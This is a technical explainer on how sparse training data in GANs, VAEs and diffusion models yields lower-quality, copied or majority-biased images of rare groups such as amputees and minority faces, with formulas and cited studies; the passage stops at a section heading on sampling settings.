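# Uneven Image Quality Across a Generative Model's Latent Space and the Demographic Bias It Causes

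## Latent spaces, training density and image quality

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Subjects that are common in the training collection tend to come out sharp and varied, while scarce subjects more often come out distorted or repetitive, or turn into something more common. This unevenness becomes a form of bias when the scarce subjects are groups of people, or the houses and streets of one part of the world. It differs from the better-known bias in which a generator shows a group too rarely, because a generator can show a group often and still depict it badly every time.

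In mid-2025, Jess Smith, a former Paralympic swimmer from Australia, uploaded a photo of herself to ChatGPT and asked for a better headshot, specifying that her left arm was missing below the elbow. The tool kept returning a woman with two arms or with a prosthesis (Rufo, 2025, *Generative AI initially excludes people with disabilities, reflecting default biases*). Digital Watch's *A Paralympian’s fight to be seen by AI* adds that the chatbot blamed a lack of data, and that the same tool drew her correctly some months later, after press attention and reported updates. The chatbot's explanation is plausible but weak evidence, since a chatbot cannot inspect the pictures its image model trained on. The updates also did not solve the problem for everyone. *Dear AI, here’s how to portray amputees correctly* (Zerfass, 2026), a Microsoft feature about one of the company's own projects, describes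 Andreas Onea, an Austrian television presenter who lost an arm at the shoulder, trying to make an action-figure picture of himself. He got images with two arms, half an arm or a shapeless stump, and occasionally a refusal.

### From a code to an image

A generator computes a picture from a code, which is a list of numbers. The latent space is the set of all possible codes. Nearby codes usually give similar pictures, so a region of the space can correspond to bearded men or to kitchens. Researchers use "latent space" for several different objects, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

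The generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, is the simplest case. A generator network $G$ takes a code $z$, typically a few hundred random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and computes the image $G(z)$ in a single pass. The latent space is the space of these input codes. During training, a second network, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates which are real, and the generator's weights are adjusted to make those estimates less accurate. This training does not require the generator to have a code for every real image, so a GAN can do well while leaving out rare kinds of pictures.

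StyleGAN, a family of GANs from Nvidia known for its artificial faces, puts an intermediate latent space, called W, between the noise and the picture. A small mapping network converts the noise $z$ into a code $w$ in this space, and $w$ controls every layer of the generator, from the coarse layers that set the pose to the fine ones that set skin texture. StyleGAN adds W because the noise has to follow a fixed bell curve, which matters for rare groups. If the training photographs contain no long-haired men, for example, the noise space must bend to close the gap. W has no prescribed shape, so it can leave the gap open.

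A variational autoencoder (VAE) gets its codes from images. An encoder network compresses a training image $x$ into a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, the program draws a code $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ with random $\epsilon$, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the image. Training minimises

$$\|x - D(z)\|^2 + \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The first term of the VAE loss penalises poor reconstructions. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, pulls the codes of all images towards a single normal distribution, so that a new code drawn at random from it decodes into a plausible image. Each training image ends up with its own region of the latent space. Where these regions overlap, the decoder outputs a blend of the images, which is why VAE images tend to look soft.

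Diffusion models have displaced both designs for most purposes; *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) traces the line from GANs to diffusion models and on to versions built around transformers, the architecture of language models. Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025), in *CORAL*, set out the standard procedure. Training mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$, in proportions that depend on a step number $t$:

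$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise, and training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2.$$

To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until an image remains. The possible starting noises form a latent space like a GAN's, except that each has as many numbers as the image. The average in the formula weights all training images equally, so a group that makes up 1% of the images contributes only about 1% of the terms.

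Running many such steps on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Latent diffusion models therefore run the process in a smaller space (Archbold, Hassan and Cheung, 2026, *Not All Minorities Are Equal*). Early versions of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open example, use an autoencoder to compress a 512-by-512-pixel image into a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers in each cell, which is 48 times fewer numbers. Diffusion happens on this grid, and a decoder then turns the grid into pixels. In these models, "latent space" means the compressed image code, and even good diffusion cannot restore a detail that the decoder cannot rebuild.

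Rodriguez and colleagues use "latent space" in another sense, to mean the bottleneck of a U-Net. A U-Net, the denoising network in many diffusion models, shrinks its input in stages to a small block of features, the bottleneck, and then expands it to full size, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The model computes the bottleneck features as it runs rather than sampling them, but they carry meaning, and a researcher can check whether they separate one class of image from another. When the training set held 100 aeroplanes for every truck, the features of rare and common classes overlapped heavily. Transformer-based generators usually have no such bottleneck, so this evidence does not automatically apply to them.

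### How a label or prompt selects a latent region

With no instructions, a generator draws from its whole latent space and common subjects come up most. A conditioning input narrows the choice. In a GAN the label enters alongside the random code, so the same $z$ can become an aeroplane or a truck. In a diffusion model the label $y$ enters at every denoising step, and the usual method, classifier-free guidance, exaggerates its effect. Training withholds the label for a fraction of the images, so the network learns to predict noise both with the label and without it. Generation then combines the two predictions:

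$$\hat\epsilon = (1+\omega)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y) - \omega\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The difference between them points from images in general towards images with the label, and the guidance scale $\omega$ fixes how far to push in that direction. (Many programs report $1+\omega$ instead.)

A text encoder converts the words of a prompt into vectors, which enter the image network through cross-attention layers. The latent region a prompt reaches therefore depends on the pictures that accompanied those words in training. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) show that FLUX.1 dev, an open model from 2024, can draw an eggplant but fails on "brinjal", the Indian English word for the same vegetable. The model has a latent region for eggplants, but "brinjal" does not lead to it. An older model, DALL-E Mini, did not interpret "whip" in "a man driving his whip" as a car, its meaning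 in African American English. Rewording the prompt can get round such failures, but it helps much less when the prompt already leads to the right region and that region has hardly any training pictures.

### Training density, share and quality

Training density is the number of training images that lie near a given kind of image. "Near" needs a ruler, and the usual one is an image encoder $\phi$, a network that turns a picture into a list of features. One can then count the training images $x_i$ within some radius $r$ of an image $x$:

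$$\rho(x) = \#\{\,i : \|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x)\| < r\,\}.$$

The count changes with the encoder and the radius, so it makes sense only as a comparison.

The number of training images of a group is only a rough measure of density. Ten thousand pictures of a group may all be passport photographs, with almost none of the same people cooking or at a wedding. Archbold and colleagues found other reasons to distrust this count, though only for latent diffusion models trained under differential privacy, a method that limits the trace any single training image can leave. They measured the harm to each group indirectly, by testing how well classifiers trained on the generated faces recognised each attribute in real photographs. On FairFace, a set of about 108,000 faces with labels for race, gender and age, classifier performance fell more for rarer groups under a moderate privacy setting (a correlation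 of −0.73). The correlation vanished under the strictest setting, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, it was weak throughout. Latino-Hispanic faces and people in their twenties each make up more than 15 per cent of FairFace, yet performance on each still fell by over 20 per cent. The suggested explanation is that some attributes, such as spectacles, depend on small patches of the face, which noise obscures first.

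Density is a property of the training set. The first property of the output to measure is share, the fraction of generated images that show a given group. Image quality is how realistic those images are, and diversity is how much of the group's real variety they cover. Prompt consistency, a separate property, is whether an image contains what the prompt describes.

Three hypothetical generators each produce 100 pictures of "a doctor". The first draws 50 men and 50 women, but 45 of the men could pass for photographs and only 20 of the women could. Its shares are equal, but its quality gap is large. The second draws 92 men and 8 women, all flawless, so it has no quality gap but underrepresents women. The third draws 50 flawless women who all look almost identical.

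Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, prove that the first case can always arise. Write $P$ for the distribution of real images and $Q$ for that of generated ones, with $P_a$ and $Q_a$ for the parts that show group $a$. Let $D$ be a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they part. If the generator reproduces every group's share $\pi_a$ exactly, then

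$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a \pi_a\, D(P_a\,\|\,Q_a),$$

so the overall error is an average of the groups' errors, weighted by share. In their illustration with two equal groups, an overall error of 1 can mean that both groups sit at about 1, or that one sits at 0.02 and the other at 1.98, on a scale that ends at 2. Smaller groups are easier still to miss. By the same formula, a group with a 5 per cent share and the worst possible error adds only 0.1 to the total.

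*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared the apparent race of people in generated images with US census data, using 100 images for each of 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname. Of the three models tested, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from the census but produced the widest range of skin tones. Imagen 4 Fast produced lighter and more uniform skin tones. An AI model assigned the race labels. The study tested fast, cheap versions of each generator, so the ranking may not hold for the better versions.

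Prompt consistency and diversity can conflict. Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, collected almost 120,000 images from 17 models. Prompts for a "disabled" or "mobility impaired" person scored highest on match with the prompt and lowest on diversity, because the models kept producing wheelchairs. The diversity score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of picture in a batch, was 1.96 in the clusters full of wheelchairs and about 2.85 in clusters with more varied settings. Wheelchairs make pictures easy to match with the word "disabled", but relying on them leaves out people whose disabilities look different.

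### FID, precision and coverage

The common measures of quality and diversity first use an image encoder, most often the photo classifier Inception-v3, to turn each generated image and each image in a reference set of real ones into a feature vector. They then compare the two sets of vectors.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) reduces each cloud to its mean $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated:

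$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

With a single feature this becomes $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A lower FID is better and means that the features of the generated images are closer in average and spread to those of real images. Archbold and colleagues measured an FID of 10.1 on CelebA without privacy protection and 38.7 under the strictest setting, where classifiers trained on the generated faces did little better than chance.

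One number that absorbs realism, diversity and share together cannot show which of them is at fault. Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *DIG In*, therefore use separate measures. Around each real feature point $h^r_j$ they draw a sphere $B_j$ that reaches to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the fraction of the $N_g$ generated images that land inside at least one sphere:

$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i=1}^{N_g}\mathbf{1}\Big[h^g_i \in \bigcup_j B_j\Big].$$

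It rewards images that resemble some real image, and a generator can earn full marks by repeating one good picture for ever. Coverage is the fraction of the $N_r$ real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image:

$$\mathrm{coverage} = \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{j=1}^{N_r}\mathbf{1}\big[\exists\, i : h^g_i \in B_j\big].$$

It rises as the generated images come close to more of the different real images. An older measure, recall, instead draws spheres around the generated images and counts the real images inside them. Hall and colleagues avoid recall because a scatter of bad images produces large spheres that contain many real images by accident. To measure prompt consistency, they use CLIPScore. CLIP, a network that matches text with images, converts the prompt and the picture into vectors, and CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between those vectors.

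All of these scores depend on which images are pooled. For example, a reference set might contain 95 faces from one group and five from another, with the two groups far apart in feature space. A generator that produces only faces from the larger group, realistically and in all their variety, would score 1.0 on precision and 0.95 on coverage. Omitting the smaller group lowers overall coverage by only 0.05, even though coverage computed for that group alone is zero.

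In a demonstration with generated faces, Vérine and colleagues degraded the pictures in two ways while keeping the proportion of men to women fixed. In one version, they added mild noise and some duplicates to both groups. In the other, they left the women's pictures unchanged and added heavy noise and many duplicates to the men's.

| Score (per cent) | Both groups lightly damaged | Only the men's images damaged |
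|---|---|---|
| Precision, all images | 79.1 | 77.1 |
| Recall, all images | 60.0 | 60.3 |
| Precision, men | 74.0 | 66.5 |
| Precision, women | 71.9 | 95.9 |
| Recall, men | 48.0 | 1.5 |
| Recall, women | 45.0 | 91.2 |

The pooled scores barely change while recall for men falls almost to zero, but this damage was deliberate. Unaltered diffusion models from 2022 still had gaps between men and women of up to 3.2 points in precision and 7.7 points in recall after filtering had brought the share of each group to its target. These gaps are modest, and rarity can hardly explain them, since the face dataset is 44 per cent men and 56 per cent women.

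### Two kinds of harm

Uneven quality can harm the people who use a tool, because the same product works worse for some of them than for others. This is called a quality-of-service harm. Zhou and colleagues measured it by swapping a single word in a short prompt for its dialect equivalent and scoring how well the picture still matched the meaning. FLUX.1 dev's score fell by 11 per cent on British words and 43 per cent on Indian English ones. The scores of the newer gpt-image-1, an OpenAI model from 2025, fell by 5 and 27 per cent, which is better for both groups of speakers but still far from even. Onea's failed action figures are another example of this harm, since he could not join in something that other people did in a minute for fun.

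Representational harm affects the group shown in an image, regardless of who made the image. Lichtenberg and colleagues describe such harms as stereotyping, erasing or demeaning a social group. Low image quality causes this harm when a generator fills a latent region that has few training examples with something more common, such as a second arm on a person who has one, or with a single stock image, such as a wheelchair for disability. Viewers then see a false version of the group or don't see it at all. Most research on this harm has measured how often groups appear and how often they are stereotyped. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 papers in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* and found only two that treated image quality as a form of gender bias.

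A single edited portrait can do both kinds of harm. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent open editors on 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age, with 20 instructions such as turning the sitter into a chief executive or a cleaner. None of the instructions asked for a change of race or skin tone. The editors lightened the skin in 72 to 75 per cent of edits of Indian and Black portraits, against 44 per cent for white ones, and changed the apparent race in 14 per cent of edits of Indian portraits, against 1 per cent for white ones. The user gets a poorer likeness, and other people who see the picture are shown a lighter face. The results can look realistic, so these changes might well not lower a precision score. Two AI models scored the edits and probably overstated the lightening. On a sample of the edits, human raters averaged about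 3.2 on a scale where 3 means no change, while the AI models gave 3.5 to 3.6. The human scores also differed by race, in the same direction.

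## How sparse training data weakens the images of a group

### A small group's weight in the average

Training lowers a generator's average error over all its training images. If group B supplies a fraction $p$ of the images and group A the rest, the average is

$$L = (1-p)\,L_A + p\,L_B,$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the mean errors on each group. Suppose that $p = 0.04$ and that the error on group B is 0.50. Halving that error to 0.25 would make a large difference to group B's images, yet it lowers the total by only $0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.01$. A cut of about 0.0104 in group A's error does as much. The exchange rate is $(1-p)/p = 24$, so a change to the network that adds 23 units of error to group B and takes one unit from group A still counts as an improvement.

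A small group also gives the model less evidence. If a dataset of 70,000 face photographs is 69 per cent group A and 4 per cent group B, it has 48,300 images of group A and 2,800 of group B. These proportions are close to those of FFHQ, the Flickr portraits used to train StyleGAN's best-known face models. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, and $\sqrt{48{,}300/2{,}800} \approx 4.2$. If faces vary equally within both groups, an average such as typical nose width is therefore about four times as uncertain for group B. Combinations of traits have even fewer examples. If one person in a hundred in each group wears a hat, the model has 483 examples from group A and 28 from group B.

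Weighting group B's errors more heavily would offset its small place in the average, but it would not add a single photograph.

### What shared parameters change

If each group had its own network, the factor $p$ would hardly matter, because multiplying $L_B$ by 0.04 does not move its minimum. A real generator has one set of parameters for everyone, and each training step follows the combined gradient

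$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,\nabla L_A + p\,\nabla L_B.$$

Sharing a network helps the small group in some respects, because what the network learns from group A about lighting, edges and the general shape of a head also applies to group B. But features that differ between the groups can produce gradients that point in opposite directions. Group A's gradient then prevails unless group B's is more than 24 times as long. Group B's gradient begins to matter only once group A's error nears a minimum and its gradient shrinks. A network with enough capacity can still learn both groups, but it learns group B late.

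Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, worked out the delay for classifiers, networks that label images instead of producing them. They compare two solutions: $\hat\theta_1$, which minimises only the majority's part of the loss, and $\hat\theta$, which minimises all of it. Under some smoothness conditions, the solutions come in pairs with

$$\|\hat\theta_1 - \hat\theta\| \le \frac{4\tau}{\delta},$$

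where $\tau$ is an upper limit on the slope and curvature of the minority's part of the loss, and $\delta$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the majority's part near its solutions. A small minority makes $\tau$ small, so the network that ignores the minority lies very close to the network that takes account of it. Gradient descent can therefore travel almost the whole way while learning only about the majority. The last stretch is short but nearly flat, which makes it slow. In a test with a minority of about 3 per cent, the two solutions differed by 0.6 per cent of the length of the parameter vector, and moving from one to the other still took an average of 469 passes through the data.

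The delay also appeared in ordinary training runs. Bachoc and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and cut one class from 5,000 images to 50. ResNet-18, a standard classifier, recognised almost none of the small class for about 60 passes through the training data. It took nearly four times as long to reach 90 per cent accuracy on that class as to reach 90 per cent overall. With 1,500 images in the small class, it still took more than twice as long. A network about four times larger shortened the delay but did not eliminate it.

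These multiples do not carry over to image generators. A classifier can reach 90 per cent accuracy overall while getting every image of a tiny class wrong, so this measure makes the delay look dramatic. Generators share the same mechanism, gradient descent on an average loss with shared parameters. But training longer to fix the delay is riskier for them, because a diffusion model that trains for too long starts to copy its training images.

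### Errors in the diffusion score

The noise prediction of a diffusion model is a rescaled version of another quantity, the score. Write $q_t(x)$ for the density of noisy images at step $t$, which says how common images like $x$ are after the program has added that step's noise. The score is the gradient of its logarithm:

$$s_t(x) = \nabla_x \log q_t(x), \qquad \epsilon_\theta(x,t) \approx -\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; s_t(x).$$

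The score is like an arrow at every noisy image, pointing towards the small changes that would make the image more typical of the training data. The model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and following these arrows, so errors in the arrows lead to errors in the picture.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, explained why the arrows are least reliable where data are rare. Training minimises the expected squared error

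$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,\|s_\theta(x) - \nabla_x \log q(x)\|^2,$$

and the expectation runs over the data. An error at $x$ therefore counts in proportion to how often images like $x$ occur, and in a region with no training images the network can be as wrong as it likes at no cost. Song and Ermon demonstrated this with points in a plane, one fifth of them in a round cloud at the lower left and four fifths in a cloud at the upper right. The learned arrows matched the true ones only near the centres of the two clouds.

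That example shows the effect of empty space more than the effect of being a minority, since the network also did well at the centre of the smaller cloud. Photographs of a small group of people are unlikely to cluster so tightly. They vary in age, pose, dress and lighting, so a few thousand photographs include almost no examples of many combinations.

Song and Ermon's remedy was to train on images with many different amounts of noise, and later diffusion models kept this approach. Heavy noise spreads the images out until they fill the gaps between groups and the groups overlap, so the score at those steps draws on photographs of every group. The benefit shrinks as the noise decreases. In the last steps, which determine fine details such as skin texture, the model again relies on only the few nearby images.

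### The pull towards the majority

When the training set contains two groups, the score combines an arrow for each. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, give the formula. With $q_{A,t}$ and $q_{B,t}$ for the densities of the two groups' noisy images, it reads

$$s_t(x) = r_A\,s_{A,t}(x) + r_B\,s_{B,t}(x), \qquad r_B = \frac{p\,q_{B,t}(x)}{(1-p)\,q_{A,t}(x) + p\,q_{B,t}(x)},$$

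and $r_A = 1 - r_B$. The weight $r_B$ is the probability that the noisy image $x$ began as a picture of group B. At the start of generation there is only noise, which fits both groups equally well, so $r_B$ is about 0.04 and group A's arrow has 96 per cent of the weight. The weights become equal only when the image fits group B 24 times better than group A. As the noise clears, $r_B$ approaches either 0 or 1, and the picture settles into one group.

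Even a perfect model of the training set would have this pull, so it is not a bias of the model. Group B appears in 4 per cent of the generated images because it appears in 4 per cent of the training data. Whether that share is desirable is a question about the dataset and the product, not about image quality. A perfect model would generate images of group B that are just as good as those of group A.

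The share depends on the steps with a middling amount of noise. When the groups do not overlap at all, the density around group A's images is simply $(1-p)\,q_A$, and the constant disappears from the gradient:

$$\nabla_x \log\big[(1-p)\,q_A(x)\big] = \nabla_x \log q_A(x).$$

The scores of clean images therefore don't depend on $p$. Song and Ermon showed that a sampler using only these scores gets the proportions wrong even when the scores are exact. Adding some noise makes the groups overlap, so $r_B$ takes values between 0 and 1 and the scores depend on $p$ again.

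Dennehy and colleagues measure how strongly an error in a group's share of the images shows up in the model's score error. Their sensitivity index is the smallest possible ratio of the squared score error to the squared error in the share. When the index is low, a model can have nearly perfect scores and still get the share badly wrong. The index depends on the noise schedule, which sets how much noise is present at each step, and a schedule that passes quickly through intermediate noise levels lowers it. In a test on handwritten digits, 40 per cent of them ones and the rest eights, a standard schedule reproduced the share of ones to within 1 per cent of its true value. A schedule with a tenth of the sensitivity missed it by 31 per cent, yet the digits looked about as good. Vérine and colleagues give an example of the reverse, in which the shares are exact but the quality is unequal.

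A conditioning input that names the group removes the pull. If the label is B, the correct score is $s_{B,t}(x)$ alone, and $p$ drops out of the formula. Estimation error remains because the network must still learn that score from 2,800 photographs, with parameters that have mostly adapted to group A. A prompt such as "a doctor" names no group, so the score still depends on the mixture of groups among doctors. Jess Smith's request specified the missing forearm, so the training proportions would not have favored adding one if the generator had conditioned on the request correctly. Either the generator did not map her words to the right latent region, or it had learned too little about that region.

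### Which classes a model learns first

A group's size does not reliably predict when the model learns it. In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified diffusion model whose training they could solve mathematically. The network has a fixed random layer followed by one trainable layer. The data are round clouds of points, one for each class, which can differ in size, spread and position.

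Part of the analysis concerns the moment during generation when a class first stands out from the noise. This requires the product

$$e^{-2t}\,\|m_c\|^2\,b_c$$

to be large enough, where $m_c$ is the centre of class $c$, $b_c$ is its share of the training data, and $e^{-t}$ is the fraction of the original signal left in the noisy image. The signal enters as a square and the share does not. A class that is 100 times rarer than another therefore needs ten times as much signal, and it emerges nearer the end of generation. The theory predicts distinct times only for severe imbalance. With a 70-to-30 split the two classes emerge at practically the same moment.

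The same paper follows each class through training. The error on new examples of a class first falls, then rises as the network begins to memorise individual training examples. Classes differ in when they are learned and when they are memorised. Variance, the spread of a class around its centre, had the largest effect on the order. When two classes were the same size but one had twice the variance, the model learned and memorised the more varied class sooner. The position of a class and its share of the data mattered less, although a strong enough imbalance could reverse the order.

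This result is hard to explain by density alone. If two classes have equally many images, the more varied one is sparser because its images lie further apart. In this analysis the model learns the more varied class first, although its lower density would lead us to expect the model to learn it last. Nicoletti and colleagues attribute this to the widely spread class having a smoother score, which is easier to fit. If the result holds for photographs of people, a model would take longer to learn ten thousand near-identical passport pictures than ten thousand varied snapshots, even though the passport pictures are much denser.

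Having fewer examples still harms a class in this model, because the model takes longer to learn the class well and starts to memorise its examples sooner. A single stopping time can therefore be too early for one class and too late for another. Changing the proportions of the training data does not solve this, because a mix that brings the two classes' learning times together moves their memorisation times further apart.

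Nicoletti and colleagues tested the theory with standard U-Net diffusion models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. They paired sneakers, the class with the lowest pixel variance, with each of the nine other classes in turn, and used 8,000 images per model. The more varied the partner class was, the earlier the model tended to copy its images relative to the sneakers. This supports the predictions about memorisation, but the experiment did not time the earlier phase, so the claim that varied classes are learned sooner rests mainly on the simplified model. Pixel variance is also a crude measure for photographs of people, because a change of background can affect it more than a change of face.

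### Overlapping features and feature borrowing

A rare class can also lose its separate place inside the network. Rodriguez and colleagues examined the bottleneck features of a model trained on a version of CIFAR-10 whose classes shrink by a constant factor, from 5,000 aeroplanes to 50 trucks. They mapped the features of real images with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar items close together. A model trained on equally large classes produced moderately separate clusters. In the model trained on the uneven set, the clusters of the rare (tail) classes, including trucks, lay inside those of the common (head) classes.

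Rodriguez and colleagues link this overlap to feature borrowing, in which images of a rare class show traits of a common class. The link is plausible because the later layers of a network can hardly produce distinct images for two classes whose features are almost the same. Pushing the features apart during training also improved the images, which suggests that the overlap is part of the cause.

The paper's clearest illustration is a set of generated tulips, a class with fewer than ten training images. The model produced small flowers in large expanses of grass that seem to come from photographs of animals. However, it used an older class-balancing method that itself encourages similar outputs for different labels, which may have made the borrowing from other classes worse. On celebrity faces sorted by hair colour, the same method often produced the wrong hair colour.

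Some of the features a model borrows from other classes do no harm. Generated tulips with the colours of other flowers are still tulips, and the extra colours make a small class more varied. The model can likewise borrow the background, lighting and even the smile in a portrait of an amputee from other portraits, but if it also borrows the missing arm, the portrait no longer shows an amputee.

The overlap could come from the small number of trucks or from the large number of aeroplanes. To find out which, Rodriguez and colleagues trained more models on balanced sets, reducing every class from 5,000 images to 100. As the classes shrank, the features scattered across the map and the clusters dissolved, but the pattern of a rare class lying inside a common one did not appear. With 50 images in every class, the model produced near-copies of its training pictures, including the trucks, and some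 were mirrored. The model trained on 50 trucks and 5,000 aeroplanes instead produced trucks whose features were mixed with those of other classes.

The comparison is good evidence that relative imbalance matters, but it does not fully isolate imbalance. The balanced set has 50 images per class, or 500 in total, against 12,406 in the uneven one. If both models trained for the 150,000 steps used in the main experiments, with 128 images per step, each image in the balanced set was used about 38,000 times and each image in the uneven set about 1,500 times. That much repetition would by itself encourage copying. The maps are also judged by eye, and t-SNE can distort the distances between clusters. The paper says at one point that the overlap comes "predominantly" from imbalance. The abstract of its published version, Rodriguez, Welfert and colleagues (2026), *Improving Generation Quality of Long-Tailed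 Diffusion via Disentangled Latent Representations*, makes the safer claim that imbalance contributes significantly.

### Copying in small groups

A diffusion network with unlimited capacity, trained until it fits its objective perfectly, would learn a density with a narrow peak at each training image. It would be useless in practice because it would generate those same images. When training images lie close together, their peaks merge and the density also covers new images between them, but the peak of an isolated image stays separate.

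Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, derive a local rule from this picture. Let $p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)$ be the probability that a random real image lies within a certain distance of $x$. With $P$ training images, the expected number within that distance is

$$P\,p_{\mathrm{in}}(x).$$

For images with very many pixels, the theory predicts that the model will copy where this number is close to zero and produce new images where it is large. Suppose that a typical image of group A has ten such neighbours on average, and that group B is equally varied but 24 times rarer. An image of group B then averages 0.42 neighbours and has a chance of $e^{-0.42}$, or about 66 per cent, of having none. For group A the chance is below 0.01 per cent. A factor like 24 is negligible in the paper's mathematical limit, but it matters a great deal in a dataset of realistic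 size.

To test the rule, Merger and Goldt trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found the two training images nearest to each generated one. They counted a generated image as a copy if the nearest was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The models copied isolated training images more often than images in crowded regions. As the training sets grew, copying disappeared first in the crowded regions, and a single model could copy in one region while producing new pictures in another. The change was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sharp switch. On celebrity portraits, the models copied pictures of people with hats more often than pictures of people without them, and the pictures with hats are also more varied.

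A copied photograph looks realistic, so copying reduces the diversity of a group's images without lowering their precision. Copying can also be partial. Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, describe memorisation as a loss of degrees of freedom. A real image can be changed in a number of independent ways and still be plausible, such as by moving an object or altering a colour. They consider an image memorised when the model's outputs near it vary in too few of these ways. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, reproduced the layout of some training images while varying their colours or textures. For a small group, the equivalent would be pictures that all have the same pose and setting but different clothes.

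Ross and colleagues also prove that adding a condition cannot increase the degrees of freedom, and they note that a model may overfit if few training images satisfy the condition. Naming a rare group in the prompt therefore has limited benefit. It stops the model from defaulting to the majority, but it also restricts the model to a handful of examples, which it may have memorised.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,000 distinct artificial strings built from rules, some common and some rare. The models reproduced strings built from common rules before those built from rare ones. They found the same order with 10,000 celebrity portraits, estimating rarity from 40 labelled attributes such as baldness or lipstick.

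The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies define rarity differently. Merger and Goldt use the distance between images, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues use the frequency of attributes. These definitions can give different results, since two bald men can look very different. The studies also measured copying differently, as Merger and Goldt recorded how often a trained model copies an image, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when a copy first appeared among the images generated during training. A copy of a rare image may appear late simply because the model seldom generates anything like it. Still, because the findings on celebrity portraits conflict, nobody can assume that images of a small group will be copied first.

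Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that diversity also fell just before models began copying their training images. For a time, the models produced too many common features and too few rare ones, even in images that copied nothing. This phase lasted longer in a smaller model. Stopping training when the error on new data began to rise mostly avoided the phase, but only by a narrow margin. Neither study sorted its images by race or disability, so the size of these effects for groups of people is unknown.

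### A cause other than density

In a GAN, the generator learns to produce realistic images from the discriminator's scores. If the discriminator scores realistic faces from one group too low, the generator is rewarded less for producing them, no matter how many photographs of that group are in the training set. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) looked for such a bias in Nvidia's FFHQ-trained version of StyleGAN3, a 2021 model.

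The discriminator scored the training photographs, all of which are real. Human raters judged 74 per cent of the 100 highest-scoring faces to be white and none to be Black. Among the 100 lowest-scoring faces, Black people were the largest group. Scores rose with the brightness of a picture and the amount of red in it. Very bright and very red pictures scored highest even though they are uncommon in FFHQ, and pink hair, which is also rare there, appeared repeatedly among the top 100. These results do not fit the explanation that the discriminator had learned to favour the colours it saw most often.

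For a second test, Grissom and colleagues collected 1,043 new faces through an image search and had people label them by perceived race, skin tone and hair length. White men with short hair scored well above everyone else. Long hair lowered men's scores, slightly for Asian men and heavily for white and Black men. Black men with long hair scored lowest. Among women, hair length made little difference except for Black women, who scored lower with long hair. These scores also do not match what the generator tends to produce, since earlier research found that the typical StyleGAN face is a white woman.

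The audit rules out a simple explanation from colour statistics, but some explanations based on the density of the training data remain possible. It did not count how many long-haired Black men FFHQ contains, and there may be very few. The search terms also differed between groups and included "locs" for Black men, so the effects of hairstyle and hair length cannot be fully separated. Grissom and colleagues examined one trained network and did not test whether its generator produced worse images of the low-scoring faces. Standard diffusion training uses no discriminator, so this bias cannot arise there in the same way.

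## Sampling and tuning settings that favour common images

Few products show users plain random samples from a generator. Developers add settings that make the average image look better, largely by moving output towards dense latent regions, where the generator had the most training examples. These settings can reduce a rare group's share of the output without any change to the model or its training data.

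### Generators without these settings

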